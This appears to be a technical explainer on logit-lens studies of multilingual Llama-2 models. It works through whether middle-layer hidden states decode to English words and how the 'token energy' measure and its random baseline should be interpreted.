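# Token energy and English-like decoding in the middle layers of multilingual Llama models

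## How middle-layer states of Llama-2 are read as English words

Llama-2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023. Nearly 90% of its training text was English, yet the models can answer prompts in Chinese, German, Russian and other languages. A popular guess is that such models work in English internally and translate at the end, which is how an Estonian news story described a chatbot in 2023. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first empirical test of this guess in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They took vectors from Llama-2's intermediate layers and decoded each as if it were about to become the next word. In the middle layers, the likeliest word was mostly the English one, even when neither the question nor the right answer was in English. They also measured how far the same vectors point towards the model's vocabulary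 as a whole, and found little overlap. It isn't obvious how both findings can be true, and the second makes it harder to say what the English words mean.

### From a hidden state to a next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model looks up a fixed vector for each token in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state (Wendler and colleagues call it a latent). A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

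At each position, a layer computes an update from the hidden states at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the existing hidden state. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

The model predicts what follows the prompt using only the final hidden state at the last position. Two operations turn this state into a prediction. One is root mean square (RMS) normalization, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed as a version of an existing technique that takes less computation. It divides each entry of the vector by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies it by a learned factor called a gain. Apart from the gains, normalization gives every vector the same length (64 in the smallest model, the square root of 4,096), so only the vector's direction affects the prediction.

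The other operation uses the unembedding matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the normalized state with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates all 32,000 logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities.

A toy model with two-dimensional states and a three-word vocabulary shows the arithmetic. The rows of U are (1, 2) for "flower", (3, 1) for its Chinese translation 花, and (−2, 1) for "stone", and all the gains are 1. A hidden state of (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so it normalizes to (0.2, 1.4). The logits are 3 for "flower", 2 for 花 and 1 for "stone", which softmax converts to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a later layer adds (6, −6), the state becomes (7, 1), which normalizes to (1.4, 0.2), and the probability of 花 rises to 93%.

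### The logit lens

Normally, only the final hidden state goes through the normalization and the unembedding matrix. But hidden states have the same number of entries after every layer, so a researcher can also send a middle one through, a method called the logit lens. In the toy model, the logit lens decodes the hidden state before the last update as "flower", although the model then outputs 花.

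Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, who trace the technique to work on GPT-2 in 2020, write it as a truncation of the model's own formula. The final state equals the middle state *h* plus the updates of all the layers still to come, and the lens sets those updates to zero:

- the model's output: softmax( U · norm( *h* + later updates ) )
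- the logit lens at *h*: softmax( U · norm( *h* ) )

The second line could return noise, because a network could hold information in its middle layers in a form that matches the rows of U only after later layers have converted it. The method is plausible because the state is a running sum. Each layer adds to it without overwriting it, so a direction has some tendency to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. This tendency is stronger in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible continuation in more than half the layers.

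In *Decoding intermediate activations in Llama-2-7B*, Rimsky (2023) decoded the states of the smallest Llama-2 model this way and got interpretable tokens at most layers except a few early ones. With the prompt "The capital of Germany is", tokens relevant to the question first appeared at layer 14 of 32. Wendler and colleagues credit her code and apply the same operation to prompts in other languages.

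### Prompts with one right answer in one language

The logit lens returns probabilities for tokens, and a token does not always belong to a language. The token "an" is common in English, French and German alike. Wendler and colleagues therefore built prompts in which the next word is obvious and belongs to one language only. Their translation task gives the model four word pairs and leaves the fifth unfinished. One prompt, from French to Chinese, ends like this (中文 means "Chinese"):

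```
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

Two pairs of the same form, for "vertu" and "siège", come before these lines. The prompt ends just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花. If the model is working through English, "flower" is the word to look for in the middle layers.

A repetition task has the same layout, but both sides are in Chinese, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills in a blank in a sentence. For "flower", the sentence describes something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

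Chinese is the main test case because many of its words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. The tokenizer breaks many non-English words into fragments, and a fragment may begin several words in several languages. Chinese is also written without spaces, which removes another source of ambiguity. The team searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translations are also single tokens. This left 139 words for which the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its English translation could be read directly from the lens output.

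They then translated the list into German, French and Russian, and dropped every word that shares its opening token with its English counterpart, as "photographier" does with "photograph". There remained 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, of which only 45, 31 and 15 respectively fit in a single token. For words in several pieces, the probability of one token is not enough, so the general measure adds up every token with which the word could begin:

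P(language) = sum of P(next token = *t*) over all tokens *t* that can start the word in that language

For "flower", the sum includes the probabilities of "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", among others, with and without a leading space. For 花, it includes those of the character's own token and the token for the byte E8 (in hexadecimal), which begins the character's encoding. This method can overcount, because "f" also begins "fire" and E8 begins the encoding of thousands of other Chinese characters. The excess is probably small when the prompt allows one sensible answer, but the figures are best read as the probability of *starting* the right word. The English and Chinese figures don't have to add up to 1, because other tokens can also have some probability.

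The team ran the tasks on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. According to the developers' paper, *Llama 2* (2023), the training text was 89.70% English, 8.38% text whose language the detection software could not identify (part of it program code), 0.17% German, 0.16% French, and 0.13% each Chinese and Russian. It contained almost 700 times as much English as Chinese, but the Chinese share was still large in absolute terms, at 2.6 billion of two trillion tokens.

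### English first, then the target language

On the translation and cloze tasks, Wendler and colleagues found much the same curve for all three model sizes. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart has any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rises steeply around the middle, then declines while the Chinese word's slowly grows. In about the last five layers, the Chinese word's probability rises sharply and becomes dominant.

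The entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which measures in bits how widely the probability is spread, changes along with these curves. An even spread over 32,000 tokens would have about 15 bits. In the first half of the layers the lens gives about 14, equivalent to an even spread over some 16,000 tokens. As far as this method can detect, the early states don't single out a word in any language. Entropy drops sharply just as the probability of English rises, then rebounds slightly during the shift from English to Chinese. For the 70-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese, the stages are as follows.

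| Layers | Entropy of the decoded distribution | Language with the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, the lens yields a distribution with an entropy of one or two bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens. The distribution is therefore confident, and the word it favours has the right meaning but is in English instead of the expected output language.

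The curves are averages, with 95% confidence intervals, over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese and 139 each for Chinese repetition and cloze. The translation prompts pool three source languages (120 from German, 118 from French, 115 from Russian), and the same Chinese target can appear once for each, so the number of independent words is well below 353. This hardly casts doubt on the main pattern, because the English and Chinese curves are so far apart in the middle layers, but it does mean that the result covers only a modest list of common nouns.

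The team also mapped German-to-Chinese translation, placing hidden states and tokens together in two dimensions. The paths of the hidden states pass through a cluster of English tokens before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones. The distance between a state and a token on the map is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit lens assigns to that token, so the map presents the lens results in another form and is not separate geometric evidence. It adds the probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary, but it cannot show where the states lie in the original space of 8,192 dimensions.

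The one exception to this pattern among the main languages occurs when the model repeats a Chinese word, where Chinese rises together with English or ahead of it. In German, French and Russian, English comes first even for copying, though less markedly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the reason, since every Chinese word on their list is a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The English stage might be easier to skip when the model has a single token for the word.

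The paper's own check on Estonian shows that tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words fits in a single token, yet on the copying task Estonian behaves most like Chinese and overtakes English already in the middle layers. Copying may need less processing in the middle layers because the answer is already in the prompt, but it is unclear why German, French and Russian would then behave differently.

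The other Estonian results, all from the 7-billion-parameter model, are closer to the main ones. In translation, the final answers are correct much less often, but the English word still appears before the Estonian one. The cloze task was too hard for the model, and its probability of success after the last layer was 0%. The lens still decoded to English in the middle layers, where the Estonian word also had slightly more than zero probability. Apparently, a model can reach a state that decodes as an English answer and then fail to produce the word in the language of the prompt.

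The Chinese tasks gave results on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, consistent with those for Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues take this as a hint that the pattern is universal, but one additional model is limited evidence. Llama-2 was already a year old when they presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. The basic observation has held up on the original model. In Llama-2-7B, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) again found a signal that is weak in early layers and clearest in late ones, though English was a weaker competitor in two models with more multilingual training. The 2024 figures describe an older, heavily English-trained family and may not hold for current models.

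### Why the tuned lens would have hidden the effect

A more refined method was available, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which adds a learned affine map before the normalization and the unembedding matrix. Each layer has its own matrix A and offset *b*, and the lens decodes A*h* + *b* in place of *h*. Training adjusts A and *b* to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution.

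The tuned lens corrects two faults of the plain logit lens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, so its average distribution differed from that of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The tuned lens reduced this bias substantially. It also handles hidden states whose coordinates drift from layer to layer, which the plain lens can't do.

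The tuned lens is poorly suited to the question about English because it is trained to match the final layer's output. If a middle state decodes to "flower" in a run that ends with 花, the training rewards a map that turns this state into 花. With enough such examples, the map would learn to translate, and the English stage would vanish from the readout even if it were present in the states. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason, saying that it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

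That seems right to me as a matter of logic, but the choice has a price.

The English result depends on a lens with known biases. A fixed preference for certain tokens could not make "flower" rise on the flower prompt and "mountain" rise on the mountain prompt, so the lens must be detecting something about the meaning of the answer. But a general bias towards English tokens could still help "flower" rank above 花 when their scores are close.

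Softmax compares tokens only with one another, so even with a perfectly unbiased lens, a probability near 1 for "flower" means only that its row of U has a clearly larger inner product with the hidden state than the other 31,999 rows have. It does not measure how much of the state's length lies along that row, or along the rows of U in general. Wendler and colleagues measured this separately, with a quantity they named token energy, and found that it was low in the same layers in which English dominates. This leaves open whether decoding to English shows that a hidden state lies along the output vectors at all.

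## How token energy is computed and what counts as low

Token energy is the average alignment between a hidden state and the rows of the unembedding matrix, divided by the average alignment among those rows. It is 100% when the hidden state aligns with the rows as closely as a typical token's row does. In the largest Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues measured about 20% in the layers that decode to English.

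That seems low compared with a typical token, but it can also be compared with a randomly chosen direction, which has no relation to the vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues don't give a value for a random direction. It could be as high as 85% or well under 20%, depending on a property of Llama-2's output vectors that nobody appears to have published. The measured states may therefore be either much less aligned with the vocabulary than a random direction or more aligned.

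### Averaging squared cosines

A logit is an inner product, so it depends on the length of the state, the length of the token's row in U and the angle between the two. Token energy uses only the angle. This discards fairly little information in the 70-billion-parameter model, because the lengths vary little. Ignoring the gains, its normalized states all have a length of about 90, and the rows of U have a mean length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Each set of vectors therefore lies on or near its own sphere around the origin, and the vectors within a set differ mostly in direction.

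The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Calculating the token energy, E, takes four steps:

1. Divide each row of U by its own length, which gives 32,000 vectors of length 1.
2. Take the cosine between the hidden state and each of these vectors, square it, and average the squares.
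3. Average the squared cosines between the rows themselves, over all pairs.
4. Divide the first average by the second and take the square root.

With *h* for the state and *u* for a row, this is:

E(*h*)² = [mean of cos²(*h*, *u*ₜ) over all tokens *t*] / [mean of cos²(*u*ₛ, *u*ₜ) over all pairs *s*, *t*]

Squaring stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling. It also discards the sign, so a state that points away from a token adds as much to the average as one that points towards it.

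The toy vocabulary from the logit-lens example has the rows (1, 2) for "flower", (3, 1) for 花 and (−2, 1) for "stone". The state (1, 7), which decodes as "flower", has squared cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 with these rows, a mean of 0.4. Each row has a squared cosine of 1 with itself, 花 has 0.5 with each of the other two, and "flower" and "stone" have 0 with each other because they are at right angles. The average over all nine ordered pairs is 5/9, or about 0.56. So E² is 0.4 divided by 5/9, which is 0.72, and E is about 85%.

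After the last update, the state is (7, 1), which decodes as 花. Its squared cosines are 0.324 with "flower", 0.968 with 花 and 0.676 with "stone", which gives an E of 109%. E can exceed 100% because a state can align with the rows better than the rows align with one another. Part of this high value comes from "stone", even though the model now gives that word almost no probability. The state points away from "stone", with a cosine of −0.82, but E uses the squared cosine, so this adds as much as a cosine of 0.82 would.

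### What "token subspace" means when the rows span everything

Wendler and colleagues introduce the measure with a hypothetical case in which all the rows of U lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space. Any component of a hidden state perpendicular to this subspace would have an inner product of zero with every row, so it could not affect the logits and the logit lens could not detect it. Later layers could still use it. The angle between the state and this "token subspace" would show how much of the state is irrelevant to the immediate prediction.

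To see how the real case differs, it helps to rewrite E with a matrix. Let ĥ be the state scaled to length 1, *v* the number of tokens, and û a row scaled to length 1. The mean squared cosine between state and rows is then

(1/*v*) Σₜ (ûₜᵀĥ)² = ĥᵀ [ (1/*v*) Σₜ ûₜûₜᵀ ] ĥ = ĥᵀCĥ

The matrix in the brackets, C, is the second-moment matrix of the normalized rows. It records how heavily the rows use each direction of the space. The mean squared cosine among the rows is the average of ûₜᵀCûₜ over all tokens, and this equals tr(C²), the sum of the diagonal entries of C times itself. Token energy therefore has the compact form

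E² = ĥᵀCĥ / tr(C²)

The matrix form also takes less computation, because C has 67 million entries for the 70-billion-parameter model, while a table of all pairs of rows has about a billion. Wendler and colleagues use the matrix form in their calculation.

C has *d* eigenvectors at right angles to one another, where *d* is the width of the hidden state (8,192 here). Each has an eigenvalue λ, the average share of a row's squared length that lies along that eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to 1. If *a*ᵢ² is the share of the state's squared length along eigenvector *i*, then

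E² = Σ λᵢ*a*ᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²

A state's token energy is therefore high when the state lies mostly along directions in which the rows have large components, and low when those components are small.

Two extreme cases show how to interpret token energy. If the rows filled a subspace of *k* dimensions evenly and had nothing outside it, *k* eigenvalues would be 1/*k* and the rest would be zero. E² would then be exactly the share of the state's squared length inside the subspace. The phrase "token subspace" refers to this case, where a token energy of 20% would mean that 4% of the squared length was inside the subspace and 96% outside. If the rows filled all *d* dimensions evenly, every eigenvalue would be 1/*d*, and every state would have a token energy of 100%, whatever its direction.

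Llama-2 is between the two. Wendler and colleagues note that U has full rank, meaning that its rows span the whole space. No direction is therefore at right angles to all the rows, so no part of a state is completely invisible to the logit lens. But the rows vary more along some directions than others. The first 25% of the principal components (directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the rows vary along them) account for 50% of the rows' variance, and the first 54% account for 80%. "Token subspace" is a loose name for the more heavily used directions, and it has no sharp boundary.

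### Token energy across the layers

For the 70-billion-parameter model translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues found that E stays mostly flat up to layer 70, then rises suddenly where the decoded word changes from English to Chinese. The squares in the last column are calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Layers | Language with the higher probability | Token energy E | E² |
|---|---|---|---|
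| 1–40 | neither | about 20% | 0.04 |
| 41–70 | English | about 20% | 0.04 |
| 71–80 | Chinese | rises from 20% to 30% | rises from 0.04 to 0.09 |

A token energy of 20% means that the root mean square cosine between a middle-layer state and the unembedding rows is a fifth of the root mean square cosine among the rows. It doesn't mean that 20% of the state points towards the vocabulary and 80% points elsewhere. In the subspace case, the share of squared length that lies in the subspace is E², not E. In the real model, the rows span the whole space, so no part of the state lies outside their span.

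The mean squared cosine more than doubles over the last layers, from 0.04 to 0.09 of a typical token's value, so the rise is larger than it looks in percentages. This rise is also the most secure of these results, because the rows of U are the same at every layer and any uncertainty about the reference value affects all layers alike. But the state's value is still far below a typical token's. A state can evidently make the model output 花 with high probability while having less than a tenth of the mean squared cosine that 花's own row would probably have.

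Around layer 40, the entropy of the decoded distribution drops from about 14 bits to one or two, but E barely changes. The state becomes decodable as "flower" without much change in its average alignment with the vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues attribute the high entropy of the early layers to their low token energy, reasoning that a state nearly at right angles to all rows has small inner products with all of them. Low energy can only be part of the explanation, because the middle layers have the same low energy but very low entropy.

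These percentages come from one model and one task. In an appendix, Wendler and colleagues plot token energy for the two smaller Llama-2 models, for the copying and cloze tasks, for other language pairs and for Mistral-7B. They describe the curves as consistent with their account but give no numerical values.

### The value for a random direction

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to right angles. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, treats this as the main difference between high-dimensional and familiar geometry. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions exactly at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. For a random direction in 8,192 dimensions, the root mean square cosine with any fixed vector is 1/√8192, or 0.011, an angle of about 89.4 degrees. A state can therefore be nearly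 at right angles to the output vectors by chance.

The matrix form gives the token energy to expect. A random direction has, on average, a share of 1/*d* of its squared length along each eigenvector of C. Since the eigenvalues add up to 1, the average of ĥᵀCĥ is 1/*d*, whatever the rows look like. Dividing by tr(C²) gives

E²(random) = 1 / (*d* · tr(C²)) = PR / *d*, where PR = 1/tr(C²)

PR, the participation ratio, measures how many dimensions the rows effectively use. If the rows filled *k* dimensions evenly, PR would be *k*, and a random direction would have a fraction *k*/*d* of its squared length in those dimensions. In the toy vocabulary, tr(C²) is 5/9, so PR is 1.8 out of 2 and a random direction has a token energy of 95%. The state that decodes as "flower" has a token energy of 85%, so it is less aligned with the vocabulary than a random direction is.

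Wendler and colleagues do not calculate PR, but their figures for the spectrum limit how large it can be. The arithmetic below is not in their paper. It uses C as defined above, with rows scaled to length 1 and without subtracting their average, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the published percentages, which may come from unscaled rows, roughly hold for scaled ones. This is plausible because the row lengths vary by only about 15% around their mean. The second, made only for the moment, is that the rows have no common direction, so their average is zero.

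The spectrum then falls into three bands. Each band adds at least (share of variance)² / (share of components) to *d* · tr(C²), and exactly that amount only when all its eigenvalues are equal.

| Principal components | Share of components | Share of variance | Least contribution to *d* · tr(C²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| middle | 29% | 30% | 0.31 |
| weakest | 46% | 20% | 0.09 |
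| all | 100% | 100% | 1.40 |

PR is therefore at most 8,192/1.40, or about 5,900 dimensions, and a random direction has a token energy of at most √(1/1.40), or about 85%. Token energy would vary little between random directions, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point if the eigenvalues are equal within each band.

This is close to the value for an entirely unstructured vocabulary. If the 32,000 rows were independent random directions, another random direction would have a token energy of about 89%. This value is below 100% because the average among the rows includes each row's cosine of 1 with itself, while the average for a state has no such term. By this measure, the published spectrum is only mildly uneven.

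A measured value of 20% would be extremely low compared with 85% for a random direction. In squared terms, the states would have about one-eighteenth of the random direction's alignment. They could be this low only by concentrating in directions that contribute very little to the rows, and even the weakest 46% of the components average 0.43 times the variance of an even spread. The final states, at 30%, would still have about an eighth of the random value in squared terms. This is possible in principle, but it would mean that the model produces words from states that align poorly with the vocabulary as a whole.

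### How a small common direction changes the answer

The 85% limit depends heavily on the assumption that the rows average to zero. Token energy is computed without subtracting the average row, but principal component analysis normally subtracts it before measuring variance, so the published percentages probably leave out any direction that all the rows share.

Let *m* be the mean cosine between pairs of rows. It equals the squared length of the average normalized row, apart from a negligible correction for pairing each row with itself. A common direction adds at least *m*² to tr(C²), and the rest of the spectrum shrinks to make room for it:

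*d* · tr(C²) ≥ 1.40 · (1 − *m*)² + *d* · *m*²

Since *d* is 8,192, the last term grows quickly with *m*. It is 0.8 at *m* = 0.01, more than half the first term, and 20.5 at *m* = 0.05, sixteen times the first term.

| Mean cosine among rows (*m*) | Effective dimensions (PR), at most | Token energy of a random direction, at most | Measured 20% divided by this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,900 | 85% | 0.24 |
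| 0.01 | 3,700 | 68% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 380 | 21% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 99 | 11% | 1.8 |
| 0.27 | 14 | 4% | 4.9 |

If the published percentages did include the average, the figures would barely change. The limit for a random direction falls to 20% at a mean cosine of about 0.054. Beyond that point, the states in the middle layers are more aligned with the vocabulary than expected by chance.

A mean cosine of 0.05 is more than four times the 0.011 of unrelated directions in this space, and squaring increases the ratio to about twenty. Because the effect has the same sign for every pair of rows, it raises the denominator of token energy and makes every state that does not share the common direction look poorly aligned. For many purposes, vectors with a cosine of 0.05, which are 87 degrees apart, would still pass as unrelated. Luisto uses a cosine of 0.1 as one of two standard thresholds for "almost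 orthogonal".

It can also make E very large. With a mean cosine of 0.05, a state lying along the common direction could have a token energy of over 400%. Yet such a state would carry almost no information about the next word, because it would add a similar amount to every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. So part of the alignment with the vocabulary that E measures is irrelevant to prediction. The rise from 20% to 30% in the last layers could in principle come partly from a shift along this direction rather than from movement towards particular words. Subtracting the average row from every row before the first step would remove this ambiguity.

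This correction is standard elsewhere. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.518 between its model's unembedding rows and their average, and it subtracts that average before scaling the rows whenever it looks for the tokens closest to a direction. This implies a mean cosine of roughly 0.27, the square of 0.518, between pairs of rows. That corresponds to the last line of the table, although the model may not have the same width as Llama-2.

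### Whether Llama-2's rows share a direction

The mean cosine among Llama-2's unembedding rows seems to be unpublished, though anyone could calculate it in minutes from the public weights. For now, the evidence comes from other models and from how training shapes the rows.

Luisto calculated the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for the tokens of its prompt, for 13 older models such as BERT, T5 and GPT-2. The mean cosine was positive for every model. The smallest GPT-2 model is directly relevant because it uses the same table for input and output. Its embeddings have 768 dimensions and a mean cosine of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean squared cosine is therefore about 0.076, and a random direction would have a token energy of 13%. A measured value of 20% would be above chance for this model.

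The same arithmetic applied to the other models' tables gives values from 7% for DistilBERT to 61% for the base version of RoBERTa. The same token energy can therefore be above chance in one model and below chance in another, so comparisons between models need a random baseline for each. Twelve of the 13 mean cosines are above 0.054, the turning point for Llama-2-70B. This favours the view that the 20% figure is at or above chance, but all of these models are older and much smaller than Llama-2, and most are not built to predict the next word.

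*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) also gives a reason to expect a shared direction in any model trained like Llama-2. It traces the direction to the optimizer, the algorithm that uses errors to update the weights. At each prediction, training pushes the row of the correct token towards the hidden state and pushes every other row away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these pushes sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent would never move the average row.

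Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, rescales each push according to the size of the row's recent gradients. Rows of rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their pushes relative to those of frequent tokens. The pushes then no longer cancel, and the rows drift together away from the origin. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam, the average of all rows was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical row. When they gave all rows the same scaling, the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, which is good evidence that the unequal scaling causes the drift.

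For Llama-2-70B, the turning point of 0.054 corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.23. Meta trained Llama-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so some drift is likely. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) attributes the drift to the output vectors, not the input ones, and cites earlier work in which the vectors spread almost evenly around their displaced centre. This resembles the case in the table above with a mild spectrum and one strong common direction.

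Two things suggest that the drift is smaller in Llama-2 than in these models. Every push is along a hidden state, so the drift can build up only if the states tend to share a direction. First, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averaged the cosines between hidden states from 44 short texts and found much lower values, though not zero, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models than in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Second, GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed learned vector to every state, which gives all states a shared component, while Llama-2's RMS normalization has no such vector. In the work on attention heads, the average unembedding row has a cosine of −0.43 with GPT-2's vector, as one would expect if training had pushed the rows away from it.

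A token energy of 20% is more likely to be near or above chance than far below it. A ratio of 0.23 would be modest compared with those measured in other models, and a result far below chance would require states that systematically point away from the directions the vocabulary uses. But this is an inference from other models, and the chance baseline is still uncertain enough to change what the result means. If the baseline is well below 20%, the middle-layer states are partly aligned with the vocabulary. If it is near 20%, they are no more separate from the vocabulary than any arbitrary direction. Only a baseline far above 20% would support the stronger idea that the model keeps its middle-layer states away from the output vectors.

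The choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used an uncentred second-moment matrix of the same kind to locate directions associated with concepts in 17 newer models. Compared with an even spread, these directions appeared to avoid the heavily used part of the space in all 17 models. Random directions did too, and using them as the baseline supported the finding in only 13 models.

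Acharya and colleagues' results for random vectors imply that, on average over their 17 models, the more heavily used half of the directions accounts for about 76% of the rows' second moment. Interpolating between Wendler and colleagues' two percentages gives about the same share for Llama-2-70B. This comparison of spectra is only approximate, because Acharya and colleagues add a small constant to every eigenvalue, use a selection of tokens in their main analysis, and don't scale the rows to length 1.

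### Where the learned gain enters

The logit lens applies the learned gains of the final normalization to a state before decoding it. Wendler and colleagues' definition of token energy does not mention these gains, so it is unclear from the paper whether the original calculation applied them.

A token's logit is the sum, over all entries *i*, of *u*ᵢ*g*ᵢ*n*ᵢ, where *u* is the token's row, *g* the gain and *n* the state after division by its root mean square. One can multiply either the normalized state or every token's row by the gain before comparing them. The logits are the same either way, but the cosines generally differ, because cosines divide by the vectors' lengths and the gain changes the length of whichever vector it multiplies. Leaving the gain out would give a third set of cosines, between vectors that the model never multiplies together. All three sets would agree if every entry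 of the gain were equal.

Wendler and colleagues simplify their formula by replacing the squared length of the state with *d*. This is correct before the gain acts on the state but not, in general, afterwards. Taken literally, the formula fits either multiplying the rows by the gain or ignoring the gain, and the paper's text does not specify which. The answer has to come from the notebooks that make up most of the paper's public code. The code was last updated in March 2024, according to *awesome-llama*, ecosyste.ms' directory entry for the repository. The choice also matters for the random baseline, because multiplying the rows by uneven gains would change C, its spectrum and any common direction.

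### Later studies rarely measure it

No study appears to report token energy for a model newer than Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. Follow-up studies of the English result have mostly measured decoded probabilities instead. For example, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applies the logit lens at each layer of a multilingual model and adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, but does not measure how much of the hidden state lies along the output vectors.

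*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) is the closest work to a geometric follow-up. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize a text's language from the hidden states at each layer, which yields one direction per language. It then assigns each vocabulary token to the language whose direction has the highest cosine with the token's vector, and checks whether the token is written in that language. Token energy also uses cosines with the vocabulary vectors, but it takes them from the hidden states themselves rather than from directions that separate languages. A language direction could match the right tokens perfectly even if it made up only a tiny part of any hidden state, so these results cannot replace a measurement of E.

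## Why a state with low token energy can still decode to English

A hidden state can decode to one word with high probability while being almost at right angles to every unembedding row, including that word's own. In Llama-2-70B, a state needs only about 0.7% of its squared length along the row for "flower" to give that token a probability of 50%. Such a small share barely raises token energy, which averages over all 32,000 tokens. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the few highest ones largely determine the probabilities.

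### How little alignment a confident prediction needs

Wendler and colleagues give the lengths needed to convert cosines into probabilities, but the calculation below is not in their paper. The state length is √8,192, or 90.5 (the paper has 90.1), and the mean row length is 1.52, so a logit is about 138 times the cosine.

The probability also depends on the other 31,999 logits. Suppose these behave like the logits of a random direction, which follow a bell curve around zero. The typical cosine is then 0.011 and the logits have a standard deviation of about 1.5. For a token with logit *z*:

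P = e^*z* / (e^*z* + S), where S ≈ 32,000 · e^(1.52²/2) ≈ e^11.5

S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. A token reaches 50% when its own exponential equals S, so it needs a logit of 11.5 and a cosine of 11.5/138, or 0.084.

| Probability of the token | Logit | Cosine | Angle | Share of the state's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 | 0.050 | 87.1° | 0.25% |
| 10% | 9.3 | 0.068 | 86.1° | 0.46% |
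| 50% | 11.5 | 0.084 | 85.2° | 0.70% |
| 90% | 13.7 | 0.100 | 84.3° | 1.0% |
| 99% | 16.1 | 0.117 | 83.3° | 1.4% |

Turning the hidden state less than four degrees toward a token's unembedding vector raises that token's probability from 1% to 99%. The cosines between the two are small, but they would almost never occur by chance. For a random direction, the highest of the 32,000 logits is typically a little above 6, which gives that token a probability of about 0.5%. Fewer than one random direction in a billion would give any token a probability of 50%.

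The effect on token energy is slight. The rows have an average E² of 1 by definition, so putting 0.7% of a state's squared length along a typical row adds about 0.007 to its E². If E was 20% before, it becomes about 21.6%. The increase is smaller if the rows share a common direction, because that direction doesn't affect the softmax and only the part of the row that distinguishes "flower" from other tokens has to be added.

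Spreading the probability over several tokens, such as "fl" and "flower", can take up more of the state's squared length. Four tokens with 22.5% each need cosines of 0.09 with the state. If their rows are at right angles to one another, they take up 3.2% of the squared length and could raise E from 20% to about 27%. But rows for fragments and spellings of one word probably overlap, and if the cosines between them are 0.5, the share falls to 1.3%.

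These figures leave out the learned gain of the final normalization, which changes the lengths and is the largest source of uncertainty. Multiplying every entry by 2 would reduce the share needed for 50% from 0.7% to 0.3%, and multiplying by one half would increase it to 2.4%, which is still small.

The assumption about the other logits matters less. Even if they were all zero, a probability of 50% would still require a cosine of 0.075. The entropy in the early layers, where no answer stands out, also suggests that the assumed standard deviation of 1.5 is about right. At that value, a random direction would give an entropy of 13.3 bits. Wendler and colleagues found about 14 bits, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.2.

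The measured entropy of 14 bits also suggests that the random baseline for token energy, which is unknown, is closer to 20% than to 85%. If it were 85%, states with an E of 20% would have logits with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the entropy would be 14.9 bits. This is weak evidence, because gains of about 3 or a single stray token with 9% of the probability would produce the measured entropy even with an 85% baseline.

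### Odds of ten to one are easy to get by chance

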